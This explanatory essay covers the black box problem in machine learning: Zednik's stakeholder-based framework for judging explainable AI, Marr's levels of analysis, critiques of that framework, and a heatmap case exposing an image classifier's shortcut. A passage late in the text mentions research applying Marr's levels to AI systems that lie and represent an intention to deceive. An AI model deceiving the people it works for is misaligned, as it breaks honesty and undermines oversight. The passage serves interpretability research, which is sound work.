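# The black box problem: judging explanations of machine-learning systems by who needs them

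## What makes a machine-learning system a black box

In computing, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding why it produces those outputs. Many machine-learning systems fit this description. In machine learning, developers supply examples of a task instead of writing out its rules, and a learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's answers match the examples. Developers can usually inspect all of these numbers, but often they still cannot explain why the system gave a particular answer.

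The explainable AI (XAI) research programme develops techniques for closing that gap. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) complained that the programme had no standard for judging when such a technique succeeds, and proposed one. His proposal starts from an account of what people lack when a system is opaque to them.

### A network small enough to follow

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function composed of many small functions, called units or neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function, which works as a kind of threshold. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to units in the next layer. One common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums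 into zero.

A hallway lamp with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. A network can compute the lamp's state from two inputs, x and y, each 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", with two units between the inputs and the output. Each unit outputs zero if the value it computes is negative. In one such network, unit A computes x + y, unit B computes x + y − 1, and the output is A − 2B. In another, unit C computes x − y, unit D computes y − x, and the output is C + D.

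| x | y | A | B | Output A − 2B | C | D | Output C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer in all four cases, but they compute it differently. In one, unit A counts the raised switches and unit B cancels the count when both are up. In the other, unit C is active only when the first switch alone is up, and unit D only when the second alone is. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by flipping switches, but they have so few weights that a reader can work out from them what each unit does.

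Developers choose a network's architecture (how many units there are, how they connect, which activation function they use), a learning algorithm, and a set of examples with the right answers attached. The algorithm, rather than the developers, sets the weights, usually starting from random ones. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. If the lamp network gives 0.4 where the answer is 1, for example, the squared loss is 0.6², or 0.36. The algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this step many times. Afterwards the developers test the network on examples they kept out of training, and if it does well they normally put it to use.

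So the developers never choose the value of any particular weight. Zednik sees this as both the strength of the method and the source of the problem. Training can find solutions too subtle or odd for a programmer to have thought of, but because no programmer chose the weights, there is no one to ask why a weight has its value.

Size also makes these systems hard to understand. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, describes networks like the one behind ChatGPT as nested linear and nonlinear functions, sometimes with hundreds of billions of free parameters. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to use each of 100 billion weights once.

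Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), grants that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of thousands of units to a new image, layer by layer, and predict how the network will classify it. The trace would still not make clear why the classification succeeded or how much each unit contributed. One reason, according to Zednik, is that the weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on the rest of the computation. In the first lamp network, for example, the factor −2 makes no difference unless both switches are up. Zednik adds that deep networks, those with many layers, often form representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto single weights. Knowing those representations is arguably more useful for explaining what the system does than knowing the weights.

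### Humphreys's definition of opacity

The analysis that Zednik builds on was not about machine learning. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was answering two colleagues, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys thought that they raise at least one, because they take part of the work of science out of human sight. He defined it like this: a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t just in case X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

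Zednik concludes that opacity is relative to an agent, meaning that a system can only be opaque to somebody, and that it is a lack of knowledge, so it is as much a fact about the person as about the machine. A system can therefore stop being opaque to someone who learns something new, even if the system itself does not change. Transparency is the opposite state, in which the person knows the elements that explain the behaviour in question. The definition is strict, since not knowing about one relevant element is enough for opacity, though Humphreys adds in a footnote that readers who want to distinguish partial from full opacity can define them for themselves.

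What counts as an epistemically relevant element? Humphreys says only that it depends on the kind of process, and mentions a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to bother with. Zednik fills this in. An element may be a step on the way from input to output, or a momentary change of state, and it is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. (He also writes that the agent knows the element, which cannot be quite right, since then nobody could fail to know one. The charitable reading is that the agent could cite it if he or she knew it.)

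There are many kinds of such elements. One person may explain a computer's behaviour by the magnetisation of its hardware registers, another by strings of binary digits, and a third by the goal that one of those strings represents. Zednik regards all of these explanations as legitimate, just as one can explain what a human being does by neurons, computations, or beliefs and desires, but they are not equally useful to everyone.

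In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge considers a narrower reading, on which an element is relevant only if it helps to justify the result. He finds this too restrictive, because extensive testing might justify confidence in a system's outputs without anyone looking inside, yet people would still want to understand the system. He therefore also counts as relevant whatever they need to understand it better.

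In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity is unclear. If relevance depends on what the agent cares about, a process cannot be opaque to someone who takes no interest in it, which seems wrong. He also raises a problem about how finely to divide the process. A scientist who divides a simulation into a few large steps probably knows them, because their results show up in the output. If the scientist divides it into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation does not count as opaque, contrary to what Humphreys wanted. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise.

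This allows for degrees and is closer to ordinary usage. But it measures opacity against humans in general, and an engineer and a loan applicant need to know different things about the same credit-scoring system. Zednik ties relevance to a person's role in relation to the system, which greatly weakens the objection about interest, because a regulator with no interest in the system still has to find out certain things about it. The worry about how fine the distinctions should be remains, although a person's task will often settle it.

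Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He believed that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings because they are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. This impossibility is practical rather than logical. According to Zednik, it depends on limits of time, money and computing power, so a technique that uses those resources better can reduce what is impossible to know, even if some systems stay opaque whatever technique is used.

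Creel doubts that speed helps make a system a black box. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it by reading the log afterwards. In her view, a system's size is what prevents people from checking it by hand. Even someone who checked every step might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

### Sources and kinds of opacity

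In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can lack the relevant knowledge, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The paper's example of secrecy is COMPAS, an algorithm that courts in the United States use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. Disclosure would address secrecy and education would address illiteracy, but neither helps much with a network of many billions of weights. According to Burrell, mathematical optimisation over so many dimensions does not match the scale on which people reason.

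Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what baffles skilled people who have full access. Her answer is a division of transparency into three forms:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, that is, of the high-level rules that lead from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data.

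Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages discovered coding errors that their field had not known about, although they knew which calculation the packages were supposed to perform. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

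The parts of a trained neural network are tiny and simple, and at least for smaller networks a person can see how the code runs through them. But people have only partial functional transparency, because machine learning involves two algorithms. Developers know the training algorithm well, but the algorithm it produces is obscure to them.

Boge drew a related distinction in 2022, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as the difference between opacity about *how* a deep network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. In the lamp example, someone who cannot work out what A and B do doesn't know what the network learned, while someone who cannot say why training ended with A and B, when C and D would have worked as well, doesn't know how it learned.

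Most research on opacity has focused on trained models. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) examine the learning process, which can be puzzling even to people who have every weight from every stage of training. One example is "grokking", in which a network's performance on new examples improves abruptly, long after it has fitted its training examples. Stein and Raidl propose treating the changing weights as a dynamical system, the kind of model scientists use to describe how a natural system develops over time. They identify three features of this system that also make complex systems in nature hard to understand. Small differences in the initial weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced (feedback), and the course of training is sensitive to the data.

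All three are part of how networks learn, so removing them would turn machine learning into something else, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and rests on an analogy with complex systems, though they admit that scientists disagree about that notion. It also mainly concerns the learning process. A finished network may be explainable even if the process that produced it is not, just as one can explain how a clock keeps time without knowing how the clockmaker arrived at the design. Stein and Raidl do reasonably expect that progress in explaining the learning process would help explain the finished network.

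### Explaining a black box or avoiding one

Researchers can *solve* the black box problem by analysing a system after training to produce a post hoc explanation. They can also *avoid* it by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow without a further technique. Zednik discusses only the first approach.

A short decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is an interpretable model. Creel discusses a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Both lamp networks pass. A decision tree with a million branches fails, so an interpretable model has to be small as well as simple in type. Cynthia Rudin has urged people to use interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

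Creel's example of a post hoc technique is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), applied to a system for medical diagnosis. The diagnostic system weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and outputs a word such as "flu". LIME works from outside the system, fitting a simple linear model to its outputs for cases close to the patient's. This linear model gives the doctor a rationale for the diagnosis. The diagnostic system did not contain that rationale in any form a doctor could have read, and because it comes from a second model, it can be wrong about the first. The degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computes is called its faithfulness, and any post hoc explanation may lack it. Faithfulness is hardly an issue with an interpretable model, because people read the model itself.

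### What opacity costs

Engineers who do not know why a system fails have trouble improving it systematically, and users hesitate to rely on it. Boge describes a poll that asked conference attendees to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk, given that nobody knew how the robot worked. All but one preferred the human. A poll of conference attendees about an imaginary operation is weak evidence of what patients would do, but the attendees did turn down a much lower risk of death.

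Opacity keeps regulators from determining whether a system handles data fairly and securely, and Zednik adds that it may hinder people from exercising their rights under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It also makes responsibility harder to assign. Boge borrows the case of an automated hiring system that ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. As long as nobody at the company can find out why, it is hard to hold anyone there accountable. An employee who followed the ranking despite having a suitable explanation of it could be directly responsible.

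Opacity can also cause problems in science. At the Large Hadron Collider, sorting algorithms discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Creel reports that physicists were considering using deep learning for this, and that some of them called the change "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the new algorithms kept one collision and discarded another. Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about opaque methods in science. They argue that astronomers imaging black holes can establish that an opaque algorithm is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods supply independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to push for explanations. Reliability may well be enough for astronomers, who want an accurate image, but April could be told that the ranking is reliable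 in general and still not know why she came last.

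## A framework that asks who needs the explanation and what they need to know

April, the applicant a hiring system ranked last, would learn little from a list of the system's weights, though an engineer who had to repair it might learn more. Zednik builds his framework on such differences. He asks what a person needs to do with a system and what they must know to do it, and he counts an explanation as successful if it supplies that knowledge.

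His running example is a system that estimates the risk to a bank of lending someone money. A learning algorithm has correlated earlier applicants' income, age and home address with their repayment records. Bank staff enter the same details about a new applicant, and the system outputs a risk score.

### Six roles around a loan system

Zednik takes his list of people from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), who in *Interpretable to Whom?* argued that nobody should ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. After discussing many situations in which people use machine learning, they settled on six roles. At the bank, the roles look like this:

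- Creators build the system. They include the engineers who design the learning algorithm and choose the training data, and the administrators who maintain the system afterwards.
- Operators enter inputs and receive outputs, as a bank teller does.
- Executors make decisions on the basis of the outputs. In Zednik's version they are back-office staff who accept or refuse applications.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decision affects, here the loan applicants.
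- Data-subjects are the people whose records are in the training data, here the earlier applicants.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system. A regulator who checks it against anti-discrimination law is one.

One person can have several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. People can also move into a role. If a judge bases a bail decision on a system's prediction and the defendant's lawyers appeal, the lawyers become examiners. Sometimes it is unclear who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves who the executor is when a system recommends a medical treatment, since the doctor is responsible but the patient makes the final decision.

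Zednik then considers what problems each of these people would face without the knowledge they need. A teller who does not know that the system expects dates of birth as YYYYMMDD will enter them wrongly and get meaningless outputs. Back-office staff who do not know that 0.794 means a fairly high risk cannot make a sensible decision. Applicants need to know which factors counted, and earlier applicants need to know which of their data the bank holds. A regulator needs to know whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk, and engineers need to know which internal variables lead from input to output.

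Some commentators have denied that opacity prevents anyone except a system's creators from fulfilling their roles. Zednik replies that they overlook how many kinds of people depend on a system. The bank example supports him, although a good manual would solve the teller's problem.

### Marr's three levels of analysis

To say more generally what kinds of knowledge people need, Zednik turned to David Marr, a vision scientist whose book *Vision* (1982) still influences how cognitive scientists explain the mind. Like machine-learning systems, brains process information and are opaque to the people who study them, so Zednik thought a standard for explaining brains might also work for those systems.

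As Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) recount in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Marr thought neuroscientists were too preoccupied with the properties of cells and wanted them to ask first what task the cells were performing. He proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as one example.

At the *computational level*, we explain what the register does and why. It adds numbers, and addition is the right operation because it fits the rules of shopping. A customer who buys nothing pays nothing, the order of the items doesn't affect the total, paying in two batches costs the same as paying for everything together, and a customer who returns an item gets its price back. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives the mathematical names of these rules (zero, commutativity, associativity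 and inverses) and derives the theory of addition from them.

The *algorithmic level* covers how the register represents numbers and which steps it takes. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the same example and mention decimal, binary and Roman numerals as possible representations. With decimal numerals, the register can add the last digits first and carry to the next column. The *implementational level* covers which physical parts carry out these steps, such as cogs or electronic circuits.

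A shopkeeper could replace the cogs with circuits, or decimal with binary, and customers would still pay the same, so nobody can tell from the receipts how the register works. Zednik adds that the register has stakeholders too. Supermarket staff operate it, customers are its decision-subjects, engineers create it and tax auditors examine it. It has no data-subjects, because it wasn't trained on anyone's records.

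In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four levels instead of three, with the additional level between algorithm and hardware. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, called the three-level analysis promising but misleading. These disputes do little to weaken Zednik's framework, which depends more on having a set of questions than on the exact number of levels.

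He depends much more on a distinction Marr drew *within* the computational level, between what a system computes and why. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, philosophers have often missed this distinction. Many interpreters take the computational level to be a statement of the task, such as detecting edges in an image, while the philosopher Frances Egan takes it to be only the mathematical function the system computes. Shagrir and Bechtel think Egan is right about the "what". Marr gave a formula for how the retina filters the pattern of light falling on it, and he called this a precise specification of what the retina does. But he also wrote of the formula's results that, unless we say why, "we have no right to call these edges". An edge is a physical boundary, so showing that the formula finds edges requires facts about the world.

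### What, why, how and where

Zednik turns the levels into four questions. A *what-question* asks which outputs the system gives for which inputs. A complete answer would be the function *f* that maps each input state to an output state. In the loan system, these states are values of variables, so a complete answer would give the value of RISK for every combination of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS.

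A *why-question* asks which features and regularities of the world the system's behaviour tracks. For the form of the answer, Zednik draws on Oron Shagrir's *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), which argues that one explains why a function suits a visual task by showing that the relations between the cells are similar to the relations between the things the cells represent. Zednik calls the relation in the world *f′*. To answer a why-question, one identifies *f′* and shows that *f* corresponds to it. At the bank, *f* connects the variables INCOME and RISK, while *f′* connects people's actual incomes with their actual risk of not repaying.

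The two answers can be very different. Suppose tellers typed 19000101 whenever an applicant left the date of birth blank, and people who left it blank often failed to repay. The system might then give a high RISK value whenever D.O.B. is 19000101. This rule is part of *f*, and a teller could use it to predict outputs. The corresponding part of *f′* is that incomplete forms are associated with unpaid loans. An applicant would be baffled to hear that the bank refused the loan because of a birth date in 1900, but could understand that a blank field was the reason.

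Zednik allows the answer to refer either to the environment in which the system learned or to the one in which people use it, and the two can differ. If the bank opened a telephone service whose software entered 19000101 for every caller, *f* would stay the same but would no longer track anything about repayment. Bechtel and Shagrir similarly hold in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* that the environment determines which computations a mechanism needs to perform, and that the mechanism may fail to perform them. Anyone answering a why-question should therefore specify which environment they mean. Their answer will still not establish whether a bank *ought* to rely on the regularity, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has objected that the framework leaves out social values.

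A *how-question* asks what intermediate states and steps take the system from input to output. The two networks for the hallway lamp differ only in the answer to this question. They give the same outputs, and the same wiring in the hallway makes those outputs correct, but one network counts the raised switches and the other does not.

Large networks rarely allow such a simple answer because single weights explain so little, so Zednik looks for more abstract states. The loan system might combine its inputs into categories that roughly match character traits. It might class someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy and therefore risky, though a bank employee would notice nothing unusual about the applicant. Engineers who knew of this category could try to change or remove it.

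A *where-question* asks which physical parts the states and steps occur in. This seldom matters on a standard computer, but some self-driving cars use neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, and engineers who maintain them may need to know which part does what. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to know where data is stored in a car that no longer works so they can recover it. Where-questions can also be about geography. Applicants may want to know which country a "cloud" service stores their data in, since countries regulate this differently.

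The table below shows which questions Zednik assigns to each role, and its last column lists the techniques he considers for each question. An input heatmap highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), a technique related to LIME, uses rules to approximate a system's behaviour in a limited range of cases. A feature detector is an internal unit that responds to one recognisable feature and influences the output. A diagnostic classifier is a second model that extracts information from a network's internal activity.

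| Role | Question | Kind of answer | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What? | Which inputs lead to which outputs | Input heatmaps |
| Executor | Why? | What an output indicates about the world | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE |
| Decision-subject | Why? Sometimes where? | Which facts about the person led to the decision | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE |
| Data-subject | Why? Sometimes where? | Which personal information the system draws on | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE |
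| Examiner | Why? Also how? Sometimes where? | Whether the system relies on something forbidden, such as place of birth | Input heatmaps, LIME, LORE, feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers |
| Creator | How? Where? Also what? | Internal states, steps and hardware that engineers can change | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers, input heatmaps |

Most of these people ask why-questions. These questions are about people, money and repayment, so Zednik says that those who ask them need to "look out" at the environment, even though the black box metaphor suggests that an explanation has to open the box. How- and where-questions require looking inside, and they matter most to creators because someone who knows an intermediate state can change it. Shagrir and Bechtel make the same distinction, writing that Marr's two lower levels belong together because both concern what is inside the mechanism.

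Researchers may still have to examine the system's internals to answer why-questions, because "looking out" describes what the finished explanation is about rather than how it is produced. One common method of drawing heatmaps, for example, uses the activations and weights of the whole network.

Zednik also defends the division on grounds of ownership. He argues that people own their personal data, while the company that provides the system owns its data structures and processes, so it makes sense for the law to entitle people to know why the system does what it does but not how it does it. This argument concerns what companies may keep private, and doesn't show that applicants need nothing more. Applicants' interests can also conflict with those of lenders, who, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, may worry about applicants who understand the system well enough to game it.

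The data-subject fits the table least well. None of the listed techniques examines the training data, so earlier applicants can't use them to find out which of their records the bank used. Tomsett and colleagues add that data-subjects may want to know what would happen if the bank deleted those records. Deleting them would not change a neural network until engineers retrained it, but it would immediately change a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new applicant directly with stored ones. The effect depends on how the system learns, which Zednik's four questions don't cover because they are about a system that has finished learning.

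### How much current techniques can explain

Zednik claimed less for his proposal as he revised it. In an early preprint, subtitled *A General-Purpose Recipe for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, he promised a step-by-step procedure for making systems transparent. In the next preprint he replaced the recipe with a "normative framework", meaning a standard for judging such procedures, and renamed the "agents" "stakeholders". He also weakened his claim that opacity had "hindered" people from exercising their data-protection rights, writing instead that it "may" do so.

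*Philosophy & Technology* published the paper online in 2019 and in print in June 2021. In the abstract of that version, Zednik replaces the mention of Marr with "accounts of explanation in cognitive science". He also spells out the aim, which is to answer people's questions so that they can perform their roles.

In the second preprint, Zednik concludes that the techniques can already make many opaque systems transparent in the sense that particular stakeholders require. Researchers can increasingly answer what-questions from operators, why-questions from data- and decision-subjects, how-questions from creators and examiners, and in some circumstances even where-questions.

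The evidence for this is thin. Zednik's main examples are a classifier of handwritten digits, a generator of images and small networks that do arithmetic. They show that researchers can produce answers of the right kind, but not whether a teller or an applicant could use them. Zednik infers these people's needs from their roles, without studying any of them. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations for laypeople were too often not useful in practice. It also reports that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but that only developers use the explanations.

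Zednik himself cautions that these techniques work well only when people can recognise what the system responds to. A heatmap answers a why-question if people can recognise the highlighted parts, and a feature detector is informative if they have a name for the feature. To use a diagnostic classifier, researchers have to know beforehand which procedures the network might be following. The patterns that machine learning finds are often too subtle for people to recognise in these ways.

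Cognitive scientists have faced a similar difficulty. Many no longer expect every process in the brain to represent something that people have a word for. They describe such processes mathematically, for instance by reducing the activity of thousands of cells to a few variables, and can still predict and influence behaviour. Zednik suggests that explainable AI might take the same approach. This could be enough for engineers, who mainly want to predict and change what a system does. He concedes that it would not help laypeople, who do not need to understand the processes behind vision but do need to know why a bank rejected their loan application.

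For those cases he suggests relying on experts. Society already trusts scientists to know things that laypeople cannot follow, and an expert witness could testify in court about a system that only the most sophisticated techniques can explain. But the experts may be uncertain themselves. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) addresses a related worry about science. Koskinen had denied that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify the outputs of opaque systems. Peters disagrees, arguing that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the work, because every inference from observed to unobserved cases can go wrong.

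Peters's reply helps with the uncertainty, but because opacity is relative to a person, the system remains opaque to an applicant who has to take an expert's word. The expert's testimony may well protect the applicant's rights, for example by establishing that place of birth played no part in the decision. But if the factor that affected the decision has no ordinary name, the expert cannot tell the applicant what to do differently next time.

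### Whether a role settles the question

The examiner's row in the table contains more than one question because Zednik is inconsistent about what examiners ask. When he discusses the computational level, he says they are far more likely to ask why-questions, such as whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with risk. He later mentions that examiners who enforce limits on data exports may ask where-questions. In his conclusion, he credits current techniques with answering "creators' and examiners' questions about how".

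A charitable reading is that examiners do different jobs. Tomsett and colleagues include safety testers, who look at what a system might do, as well as auditors and forensic investigators, who look at what it has done. They think that examiners need both explanations of outputs and information about internal workings. Some examiners also advise creators on how to improve the system. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, also say that auditors may need to know both how inputs influence outputs and which internal mechanisms are responsible. An auditor who suspects that a bank discriminated last year can learn a lot from why-questions, but if the auditor has to certify that the system will not discriminate in untested circumstances, knowing its internal steps would help a great deal.

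That removes the contradiction, but then we can't tell which question to answer from the word "examiner" alone. We also have to know what the examination is for.

Suresh and colleagues object more broadly that frameworks that start from roles conflate what people know with what they need. Creators may get detailed debugging tools because they know machine learning, but an auditor without that expertise might want the same detail. Doctors and patients who use a diagnostic system to make decisions are both executors, but they probably need different explanations because they know different amounts of medicine. People's needs also change as they become familiar with a system, even if their role stays the same. And almost everyone has some goals in common, such as finding out whether a system is biased.

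Suresh and colleagues instead describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theories from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. Needs are divided into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. A loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but remember that banks used to avoid lending in her neighbourhood, so she would quickly see what it could mean if her home address counted heavily. Calling her a decision-subject leaves out this knowledge. Suresh and colleagues could consistently describe the people and needs in 58 papers on interpretability with their scheme. This shows that its vocabulary is rich enough, but it doesn't show that explanations designed with it work better.

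Zednik can answer part of this. In a footnote he acknowledges that people in the same role differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, and he sets these differences aside. Doing so is defensible if a person's role determines what they ask and their knowledge determines the form the answer should take. A doctor and a patient can both ask why a system recommends a certain drug, and each can get an answer in terms they understand. Tomsett and colleagues had already said that one person can fill several roles.

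The reply does not cover changes in what people ask. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. So it seems best to treat a role as a job someone is doing at the moment, rather than as a kind of person. Zednik's table would then offer sensible first guesses, which a designer would have to check by asking people what they are trying to do. Boge's objection, which concerns people's ultimate aims, also gives some support to this approach.

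Winikoff and colleagues also list types of question that are not among Zednik's four. People ask why a system did *not* do something, what it would do if the input were different, how to change the input to get a certain outcome, and which changes would leave the outcome as it is. Most of these can be expressed in terms of *f*. "What if?" applies *f* to another input, and "how to be that?" looks for an input for which *f* gives the desired output. That makes them what-questions, which Zednik assigns to operators. But Tomsett and colleagues expect loan applicants in particular to want to know how they could get a lower risk score. Applicants also need the link to the world that a why-question provides, since they can change their income but not the variable INCOME. Zednik's four questions can therefore cover this request only if decision-subjects are assigned both what-questions and why-questions.

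### Marr's levels and trained networks

Zednik's use of Marr's levels faces a difficulty. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that "only trivial applications" of the levels to a trained network are possible until someone has interpreted its internal states. Without an interpretation, one can correctly call the lists of numbers inside the network its representations and the calculation from input to output its algorithm, but this doesn't explain what the numbers represent.

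Earlier work avoided the problem by applying Marr's levels to the *learning process*. Hamrick and Mohamed did this for a system that learns from rewards. The computational level was the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm, and the implementational level was the choice of software and network design. This may help engineers design a system, but it does not show what the trained network represents.

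In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the same situation for the systems behind chatbots. These systems have abilities that nobody could predict from the objective, the data and the design, even though all three of Marr's levels seem to be covered. We understand the hardware very well, the algorithm is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and we tend to think we know which problem the system is solving because its developers specified a training objective, usually predicting the next piece of text.

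Zednik has a good reply on how-questions. He never accepted a list of weights as an answer, and he asks for abstract states such as the category of foolhardy applicants. Davies and Khakzar themselves believe that researchers can now use newer techniques to study trained networks at the level of representations and algorithms. So their argument does not count against asking how-questions, but it does mean that every answer depends on an interpretation, which may be mistaken. This makes Zednik's optimism about current techniques look somewhat premature.

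Keller and Eisenmann's observation about the training objective matters for why-questions, which are about what a system has picked up from its environment. The developers of the loan system know that they wanted it to predict repayment and trained it to do so, but they can't infer from this which regularity it uses. It could be the blank date of birth.

Researchers have also used Marr's levels of analysis to sort the techniques. Counterfactual explanations state how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Davies and Khakzar compare these and heatmaps to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimuli and responses without considering mental states. They compare newer work on the inside of networks to the "cognitive revolution" that displaced behaviourism in the 1960s. They divide this newer work into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents,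 and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. Both would fall under Zednik's how-question. The division is useful because a researcher can discover that a network represents the subject of a sentence without knowing what it does with that information.

Comparing heatmaps to behaviourism is a little unfair. Davies and Khakzar say that people still need to know why a system gave a certain output, especially in areas such as healthcare, and they do not claim that the newer work makes heatmaps obsolete. On Zednik's view, this is what most stakeholders need to know.

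He and colleagues want researchers to state the level of their claims in every study. If a language model completes sentences grammatically, a researcher can claim that it has this ability (computational), that it first finds the subject and then works out whether the subject is singular or plural (algorithmic), or that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number (implementational). They also apply the levels to deception. At the computational level, researchers would ask what it means for an AI system to lie and what determines whether it does. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the system represents the truth and the intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they would ask which layers or units are involved.

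He and colleagues place a network's neurons at the implementational level, which Zednik reserves for hardware. This difference can cause confusion, because a claim that certain units encode the number of the subject answers a how-question for Zednik but an implementational question for He and colleagues. Zednik's usage is closer to Marr's cash register example, since the units are parts of a mathematical function that can run on different chips. But He and colleagues' usage makes the implementational level useful in everyday research, where the chips hardly matter.

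He and colleagues also observed that much of the existing research concentrated on implementation, with some work on algorithms, while the computational level remained "relatively underexplored". If Zednik is right that most stakeholders ask why-questions, researchers had put the least effort into what most people need. The imbalance is probably smaller than this suggests, because He and colleagues were writing mainly about research on the internals of networks, and a large older literature covers heatmaps and similar methods.

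Researchers also disagree about which technique suits whom. Dhar and colleagues recommend methods for four groups: developers, operators, validators and subjects. Like Zednik, they would reserve techniques that trace a network's internal mechanisms for developers. But they consider heatmap methods and LIME best for developers and validators, and they recommend counterfactual explanations for bankers and customers because these clearly connect inputs, outputs and possible alternatives. Zednik had recommended heatmaps to operators, and he seems to be right for one purpose. If a RISK value is suspiciously high, a heatmap can show the teller that a wrongly formatted date of birth counted heavily and that a misspelled surname hardly counted. But a customer can't learn from a heatmap what income would have been enough.

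## A heatmap that exposed an image classifier's shortcut

Input heatmaps are the only technique that appears in every row of Zednik's table. One of their best-documented successes concerns a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the classifier did about as well on horses as a deep neural network but relied heavily on a copyright tag in the corner of some of the pictures.

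Clever Hans was a horse that found answers by watching his questioners' faces, which made him seem to understand language and do arithmetic. He could not answer when he couldn't see them. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, machine-learning researchers use his name for models that solve a task with cues nobody intended them to use, called shortcuts or spurious signals.

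Lapuschkin and colleagues, acting as examiners, asked a why-question: which regularity in the photographs does the classifier track when it outputs "horse"? They couldn't learn this from its test score, because the test photographs carried the same tags as the training photographs.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains one output at a time. LRP treats the output, such as the score for "horse", as an amount of relevance to divide among the pixels. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, passing each unit's relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A contribution is the earlier unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.

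Suppose a unit receives the inputs 1 and 2, with weights 3 and 1. The contributions are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the unit's value is 5. If this unit is the output, its relevance is 5, and the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 2. If it is a hidden unit that has received a relevance of 10 from later layers, the inputs receive 6 and 4.

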